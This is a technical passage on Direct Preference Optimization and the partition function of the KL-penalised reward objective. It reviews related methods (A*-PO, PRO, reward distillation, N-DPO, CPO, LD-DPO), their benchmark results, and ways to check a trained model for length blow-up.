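which is about 2,200 at β = 0.1, for every prompt. The quantile never exceeds 1, so Z is finite even if the original reward is heavy-tailed or grows with length. In exchange, the new reward ignores how much better one response is than another. Its quantiles also come from samples, but an error in a quantile is far smaller than a typical error in Ẑ. In their tests on LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 32.7% of test cases after this training and 30.2% after DPO, compared with 20.9% before either.

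### Rewards of 0 or 1

Sampling works much better if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Let p be the probability that the reference model answers correctly. Then

Z = 1 + p (exp(1/β) − 1)

so estimating Z only requires estimating p. Response length has no effect on Z except through p. The relative error is at most √((1 − p)/(pN)), however small β is.

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*. Their method, A*-PO, first samples eight answers to each prompt from the reference model and uses them to estimate V* = β log Z, the best possible value of the objective. It then trains the policy on one new answer per prompt at a time, adjusting β log(π/π_ref) towards r − V*. If V* is exact, the optimal policy fits this target perfectly for every answer.

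Eight samples can all miss the correct answers if those are rare. With p = 0.05, all eight answers are wrong 66% of the time, and the estimate of V* is then zero. The true value is 0.70 at β = 0.1 but only 0.14 at β = 0.5, so a larger β makes this error smaller. Brantley and colleagues use β = 0.5 for the estimate and β = 0.001 for training the policy.

Their main theorem assumes that the reference model answers every prompt correctly with probability at least v, where v is above zero. It bounds the gap in average reward between the trained policies and the optimal one. The part of this bound that comes from estimating V* is proportional to

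( min{exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v}² / N )^(1/4)

With β = 0.1 and v = 0.05, the assumption reduces the first factor from about 22,000 to 20. Because this part of the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, halving it takes 16 times as many.

The theorem uses the same β in both stages, but the experiments use different values, so it does not cover them directly. For a prompt with p = 0.5, the first stage estimates V* at about 0.72. At β = 0.001, the second stage's targets then require multiplying the probability of each correct answer by about e²⁸⁰. No policy can meet these targets, because doubling the probability of every correct answer would already bring their total to one. The first-stage estimate serves more as a baseline for judging answers than as the true log partition function.

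The method still performed well. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on competition mathematics. Besides GRPO, the table includes PPO, which trains a second network to predict rewards, and REBEL, which learns from differences between pairs of answers.

| Method | Score on MATH500 (%) | Training time (hours) | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.8 | none | 0 |
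| PPO | 74.4 | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 76.2 | 11.0 | 0.078 |

For the two smaller models, A*-PO scored slightly below the best alternative but trained faster. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the final score rose with the number of first-stage samples up to about eight, then levelled off. With a context of 16,384 tokens, A*-PO matched PPO's average score on four sets of competition problems (21.6% against 21.5%) in 49 hours instead of 88. Eight samples were thus enough even for long responses, which is plausible because the formula for Z does not include the number of possible responses.

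### Why no general procedure exists

For arbitrary rewards, no sampling scheme can offer such guarantees. As described earlier, Lin and McCarthy encode a computer program's behaviour in a reward, so that Z is 1 + k if the program halts and 1 otherwise. If the program halts after a very long run, only one string records that run, and the reference model will almost never generate it. The average over any feasible sample will then be close to 1, whatever k is.

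Lin and McCarthy illustrate the obstacle by constructing a single reward for which Z is either 1 or 2, but the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot prove which. The program in this case searches for a contradiction in the axioms. Proving that Z = 1 would amount to proving the axioms consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

They use the same reward to show that no proof can establish a finite upper bound on the variance of an importance-sampling estimate, for any sampling model that assigns next-token probabilities and always stops. The variance may well be finite all the same. The result also covers averaging exp(r/β) over samples from a terminating reference model.

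DPO fits some of their assumptions. A program can quickly calculate the weight π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) of any given response, and there are infinitely many responses without a length cap. But DPO does not fit their assumption that the models can represent every weighting a program can calculate in a reasonable time, which requires the idealised Transformers described earlier. Their results also concern procedures that work for every reward in such a family, or for one specially constructed reward, so they do not rule out finding Z for a simple reward, as the one-state model shows.

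A known upper limit on the reward makes Z computable. Lin and McCarthy prove that the sum of string weights is computable if no string's weight exceeds its probability under some terminating model that generates one token at a time. If no reward exceeds R, dividing every weight by exp(R/β) meets this condition, with the reference model as the terminating model. A program can then add up the weights of responses until their total reference probability is above 1 − δ, for any small δ. The remaining responses contribute at most δ exp(R/β) to Z. In the halting construction, no such limit on the rewards can be known in advance.

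Lin and McCarthy also recommend a length cap, but warn that the finite sum can still be intractable. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no randomised method can guarantee a good approximation for every such sum in time polynomial in the maximum length. The hard cases have weights that vary enormously between strings. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the weights exp(r/β) differ by a factor of at most about 22,000, so 2.2 million samples are enough for a relative error of 10% or less, whatever the length cap.

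## What DPO training learns without computing the partition function

The DPO loss does not contain Z. If there are finitely many pairs and every response has positive probability, the loss and its gradient are finite. Training therefore runs the same way whether the partition function for the true reward behind the judges' preferences is finite or infinite.

### The implicit reward's own partition function

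The implicit reward β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) always has a finite partition function. Substituting it into the definition gives

Σ_y π_ref(y) · π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) = Σ_y π_θ(y) = 1

The last step requires only that the policy π_θ terminates. If it sometimes generates text without end, the sum is the probability of a finite response, which is below one. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues describe training as fitting an implicit reward "whose optimal policy is simply" π_θ. This is true of every terminating policy at every stage of training, even one that writes gibberish, so it is not evidence that the policy matches the judges' preferences.

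An infinite Z breaks the link between the policy and the true reward. No implicit reward can equal a reward with an infinite Z, even after adding a constant, which is why Theorem 1 of the DPO paper needs a finite Z. On finitely many responses, however, an implicit reward can match any reward r. Let D be the set of responses in the data, and let Z_D be the part of Z that they contribute. Pick any s between 0 and 1, and give each response in D the probability

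π(y) = s · π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_D

However the remaining probability 1 − s is spread over all other responses, the implicit reward on D equals r plus a constant, so it correctly predicts every preference between these responses.

If Z is finite, the optimal policy has this form with s = Z_D/Z. If Z is infinite, the fit on D is just as good, but no value of s is correct. In the example with one point per token, reference probabilities 1/2ⁿ and β = 1, an exact fit to data covering lengths 1 to 10 gives the one-token response a probability of at most 0.0175. If the data cover lengths 1 to 100, that probability is at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Every finite dataset has an exact fit, but the fits do not approach any policy as the data grow.

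### What the loss leaves undetermined

The free choice of s is a problem even when Z is finite. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, demonstrate it on a single pair by multiplying both probabilities by the same number M:

β log(M π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(M π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) = β log(π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

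The two copies of β log M cancel, so the loss does not change. In the sky-blue example, suppose the data compare only the sentence and the paragraph. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.38 and 0.34, which leaves 0.28 for the two-word answer. A policy that halves the first two probabilities to 0.19 and 0.17 has the same loss, although it gives the two-word answer, the worst of the three, a probability of 0.64.

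Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this "likelihood underdetermination" in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. In the undated blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, Cho makes the related point that the loss does not ensure that a preferred response is more likely than an arbitrary string outside the data. Cho suggests drawing the pairs from the current model instead of the reference model, but offers no experiments.

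The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses often fall during training. Some decline is expected because, as Rafailov and colleagues note in *From r to Q*, the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is negative whenever the two models differ. For the optimal policy in the sky-blue example, it is −0.27. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. This makes those responses resemble the model's own output, so their average implicit reward should fall too. It did in an experiment with Pythia 2.8B, but it stayed above zero without the fine-tuning. Falling probabilities are therefore compatible with correct training, but the loss does not control where the lost probability goes.

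### A loss with no minimum

The loss on a single pair also has no minimum. The table uses β = 0.1 and lists each response's probability as a multiple of its reference probability.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.095 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.095 |
| 1 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.001 |

The loss keeps falling as the rejected response becomes less likely, but it reaches zero only if that response has probability zero, which a softmax output never gives. Because token probabilities multiply, modest changes to each token can make a response far less likely. Making every token in a 100-token response 21% less likely lowers the response's probability by a factor of about 10¹⁰.

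*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2024) analyses datasets in which each response appears in only one pair and the model can set each response's probability freely. The loss then approaches its lower limit only if the ratio of each rejected response's probability to that of its preferred partner approaches zero. The preferred responses can also become very unlikely, leaving nearly all the probability on responses outside the data. Changing β affects how fast training moves the ratios towards zero, but not the limit they approach.

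Fisch and colleagues also study a toy model that scores a text only by how often each token occurs in it. When the preferred and rejected responses are similar and equally long, training moves probability from the preferred response to a string that repeats only the token most overrepresented in the preferred response compared with the rejected one.

The loss has no minimum because each pair has only one label, so the preferred response always wins, and under the Bradley-Terry model a response that always wins has an infinitely higher reward. If four judges compare the same pair and split three to one, the loss has a minimum at a reward gap of log 3, or 1.10. At β = 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities then rises by a finite factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Multiplying both probabilities by M still leaves the loss unchanged.

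The DPO loss can lack a minimum, and the partition function Z can be infinite, but either problem can occur without the other. If only two responses are possible, Z is finite for every reward, but the loss on a single preference label still has no minimum. If the reward is one point per token, Z is infinite, but the loss on any finite set of responses has a minimum if the labels include enough disagreement.

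### Proximalized Preference Optimization

Guo and colleagues locate the underdetermination by rewriting the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs of responses, as

−β E[s(y) log π_θ(y)] + ½ E[KL(½ ‖ σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)))]

Here s(y) is the probability that y beats a randomly drawn response, minus one half, and r̂ is the implicit reward. The KL divergence is between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with the modelled probability that y₁ wins. The first term raises the probability of responses that usually win. The second term is smallest when all implicit rewards are equal, so it keeps the policy near the reference model. Ordinary DPO estimates both terms from the labelled responses alone, and multiplying all their probabilities by M then leaves both terms unchanged.

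Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, extends the second term to every possible response. Listing them all is impossible, so PRO treats all unlabelled responses as a single item, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. The loss therefore accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. They prove that an optimum exists if the second term has enough weight.

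For preference pairs, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with added ties between each labelled response and the combined item. Suppose there is one labelled pair, and half of all draws for comparison give the combined item. The optimum then puts the preferred response's implicit reward 0.528 above that of the combined item and the rejected response's 0.528 below. At β = 0.1, and with tiny reference probabilities, the preferred response becomes about 200 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 1/200 as likely. The added ties fix both probabilities by assuming that unlabelled responses are neither better nor worse than labelled ones, so PRO does not recover the optimal policy for the true reward either.

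In tests on Pythia 6.9B with a dialogue dataset and β = 0.1, DPO's responses became much longer during training and its win rate fell sharply. With PRO, response length and win rate stayed close to their values at the first evaluation. On Mistral 7B, PRO scored 20.2% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 18.4%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, PRO scored 29.0% and DPO scored 19.2%.

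### Reward model distillation

Fisch and colleagues replace the win-or-lose label with a number. They first train an ordinary reward model r and then minimise the squared difference between its reward gap and the implicit one:

( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − [r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)] )²

For one pair, this loss is smallest when the gaps are equal. With a reward gap of 2 and β = 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities changes by a factor of e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸. The factor M still cancels, so another version of the loss adds a penalty proportional to KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This penalty rises when the policy gives low probability to responses that the reference model often produces.

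Distillation does not solve the problem of an infinite Z. Fisch and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that if the training pairs cover all possible responses, a policy that minimises the distillation loss also maximises the penalised objective. They assume that the reward is finite for each response, but not that Z is finite. If the reward is one point per token and the pairs are drawn from the reference model, policies can bring the loss as close to zero as desired, but none reaches zero, so there is no minimiser for the theorem to apply to.

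They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a separate reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. By choosing which pairs to include, they varied how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80%. When the longer summary won at most half the time, all the distillation methods beat DPO. The best usually drew on five reward models with different length biases. On a dialogue dataset without this manipulation, the five-model version beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons and DPO did so in 64.2%. Distillation's advantage appears mainly when the preference data are misleading.

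### Normalized Rewards

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that a softmax model's own partition function is always 1. They argue that DPO lowers the probability of the responses in the data because its loss ignores this constraint. Their remedy, N-DPO, adds the penalty

λ ( log [ (p_θ(y_w) + p_θ(y_l)) / (p_ref(y_w) + p_ref(y_l)) ] )²

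where λ sets its strength and p(y) = π(y)^(1/|y|) is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The penalty is zero when the total for the pair is the same as under the reference model. Multiplying both probabilities by M now changes the loss.

However, the penalty does not follow from the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. A softmax model always satisfies that constraint, however the probabilities of any one pair change. In the sky-blue example, the reference model gives the sentence and the paragraph a total probability of 0.4, and the optimal policy gives them 0.72, so holding the total at 0.4 would prevent the model from reaching the optimal policy. The penalty also uses per-token averages, which do not sum to 1 over all responses.

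The case for N-DPO therefore depends on its results. The table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. It also gives the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, in percentage points relative to the model before preference training.

| Model | Win rate, DPO (%) | Win rate, N-DPO (%) | Other tests, DPO | Other tests, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
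| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo 7B | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.6 | +0.7 |

The relative gain in win rate for Llama is 15%, although the paper's abstract gives more than 20%. N-DPO also divides DPO's log-probabilities by length, but in an ablation, the penalty helped beyond this change. Adding the same penalty to SimPO slightly lowered its win rate for Mistral and Llama but raised it for OLMo.

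Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens cause much of the fall in probability. In the Llama model trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest fall within a response was typically around 10. At β = 0.1, a fall of that size in one token lowers the implicit reward of the whole response by about 1. This may explain why answers can improve even though their total probability falls.

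### A claimed hidden assumption

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO's derivation depends on another unstated assumption. According to their Theorem 3.5, DPO optimises the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback only if the optimal policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

The sky-blue example shows that the substitution into the Bradley-Terry model is correct even when the supposed assumption fails. Judges usually prefer the paragraph to the sentence, but the optimal policy gives the sentence the higher probability. With β = 1, the log-ratios are 1.233 for the paragraph and 0.233 for the sentence, and their difference of 1 equals the gap in reward. The substitution depends only on the formula for the reward gap, which Yang and colleagues themselves state without the assumption.

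Their condition does matter for a different conclusion, that the trained model will give the preferred response more often than the rejected one. Neither DPO nor the penalised objective guarantees this. A falling loss shows only that the preferred response has become more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model.

Yang and colleagues also warn that training may stall before the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one. The weight of a pair's gradient starts at 0.5 and shrinks as training raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. If the reference model makes the rejected response e⁵⁰ times as likely as the preferred one, the weight at β = 0.1 has fallen to 0.007 by the time the two are equally likely. Such ratios are plausible when the rejected response is much shorter.

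The proposed remedy, CPO, adds γ times the average of log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) to the objective, with γ above zero. This objective has no maximum, even with only two possible responses, because the added term grows without limit as π(y_l) tends to zero, while the expected reward and the KL divergence stay finite. A policy that satisfies the paper's condition for an optimum can therefore be at most a local maximum. In the loss, the added term becomes a margin by which the preferred response must win, and this margin may be useful in itself. On Llama 3 8B, CPO scored 26.6% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%.

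### Checking a trained model

Many policies share the same loss, so one has to sample from a trained model to learn what it does. A useful check compares responses drawn from its full softmax distribution, with the highest length cap that compute allows, to the reference model's responses to the same prompts. The median length, the upper percentiles and the share of responses that reach the cap are more informative than the mean alone. If none of 10,000 independent responses reaches the cap, the true share is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

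Raising the length cap shows how many of the cut-off responses would have finished, but not whether the partition function Z is finite. Retraining with DPO on the same pairs would not show this either, because the loss does not depend on the cap. An infinite Z can cause response lengths to cluster near the cap, but testing for this would require retraining with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty at several caps.

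Retraining with a different β is also informative, but response length may not change smoothly with β. The table gives the mean response length under the optimal policy in the one-state model, with a stopping probability of 0.01 and a reward of 0.0005 per token.

| β | Mean length |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 114 |
| 0.2 | 133 |
| 0.1 | 198.5 |
| 0.05 | 19,867 |
| 0.04 | no optimal policy |

A developer who stopped at β = 0.1 would see only moderate growth. A DPO-trained model may not follow this pattern, because training usually ends well before the loss stops falling and the data may not contain very long responses.

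The implicit reward's partition function provides another check, because it equals exactly 1 for any terminating policy. One can estimate it by sampling responses from the reference model and averaging π_θ(y)/π_ref(y). If the average over 10,000 responses is 0.01, the sample misses most of what the trained model writes, and any estimate based on it, including an estimate of Z, is unreliable. An average near 1 is reassuring, but the sample can still miss a rare kind of response, such as an occasional loop.

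The decoding method should be the same in every comparison. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues applied beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial responses at each step, to Pythia 2.8B models trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. On 256 test prompts, using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, although GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as overoptimisation of the implicit reward. Changing the number of beams did not change the models or the true reward, so the growth in length is not evidence about Z.

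### Other causes of long responses

Preference data biased towards longer responses are a common cause of long outputs. In the Reddit data that Fisch and colleagues relabelled, when one response was at least 10% longer than the other, it was preferred 61% of the time. DPO can learn this bias from short responses alone, whereas Z depends on how reward behaves at lengths that may not appear in the data.

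The loss can also amplify a small bias, because the implicit reward is a sum of token log-ratios. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.01. This adds 4 to the log-ratio of a 400-token response and 1 to that of a 100-token response. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward gap moves by 0.3 in favour of the longer response. These effects roughly cancel if longer and shorter responses win equally often, but if longer ones win more often, training can easily lower the loss by making the model slightly more likely to continue writing.

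Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different explanation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two response probabilities and find that the derivatives, ignoring sign, have the ratio

|∂L/∂π_θ(y_w)| / |∂L/∂π_θ(y_l)| = π_θ(y_l)/π_θ(y_w)

The derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are equal in size at every length. With respect to the probabilities themselves, the derivative is usually larger for a longer response, because its probability is usually lower. This difference has been used to argue that DPO favours longer preferred responses. The argument is weak because the ratio of the two derivatives depends on the choice of variable, and the training software computes log-probabilities.

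The LD-DPO paper's remedy is more convincing than its explanation. LD-DPO takes the tokens in the longer response that extend past the length of the shorter one and multiplies their log-probabilities by a number α between 0 and 1. It leaves the log-probabilities of all other tokens unchanged. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and α = 0 ignores the extra tokens. The table gives average response lengths in tokens on AlpacaEval 2.

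| Model | Before preference training | DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452 | 487 | 449 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 167 | 235 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373 | 437 | 356 |

DPO lengthened the answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, covering six models and two benchmarks. LD-DPO removed most or all of this growth and had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO for every model, although Liu and colleagues report LD-DPO's results at the best α for each model. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, most of the reduction came from lowering α from 1 to 0.5, and the best scores were at 0.5. DPO and LD-DPO used the same preference data and the same β, so the difference comes from how they treat the extra tokens, and an infinite Z is not needed to explain it.

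The effect of DPO on length also varies between datasets. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and its answers became 21% longer. Yang and colleagues trained the same model on a different version of that dataset, and DPO made its AlpacaEval 2 answers about 4% shorter.

Underdetermination cannot be the only cause either. Guo and colleagues also tested KTO, which learns from individual responses marked as good or bad rather than from differences within pairs, and the average response still grew from 113.6 to 235.6 tokens during training. Cho says students have reported that DPO models prefer long responses even when preferred and rejected responses do not differ in length, but gives no data.

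Retraining on pairs of equal length would help separate these explanations. If the growth disappears, biased data or the summing of log-ratios probably caused it. If it remains, Z could still be finite, since a reward that levels off at 10 points can also make the optimal responses thousands of tokens long. Z could also be infinite even if responses are short, because very rare loops can make it infinite without appearing in the data, and DPO would then have no examples of them to learn from.
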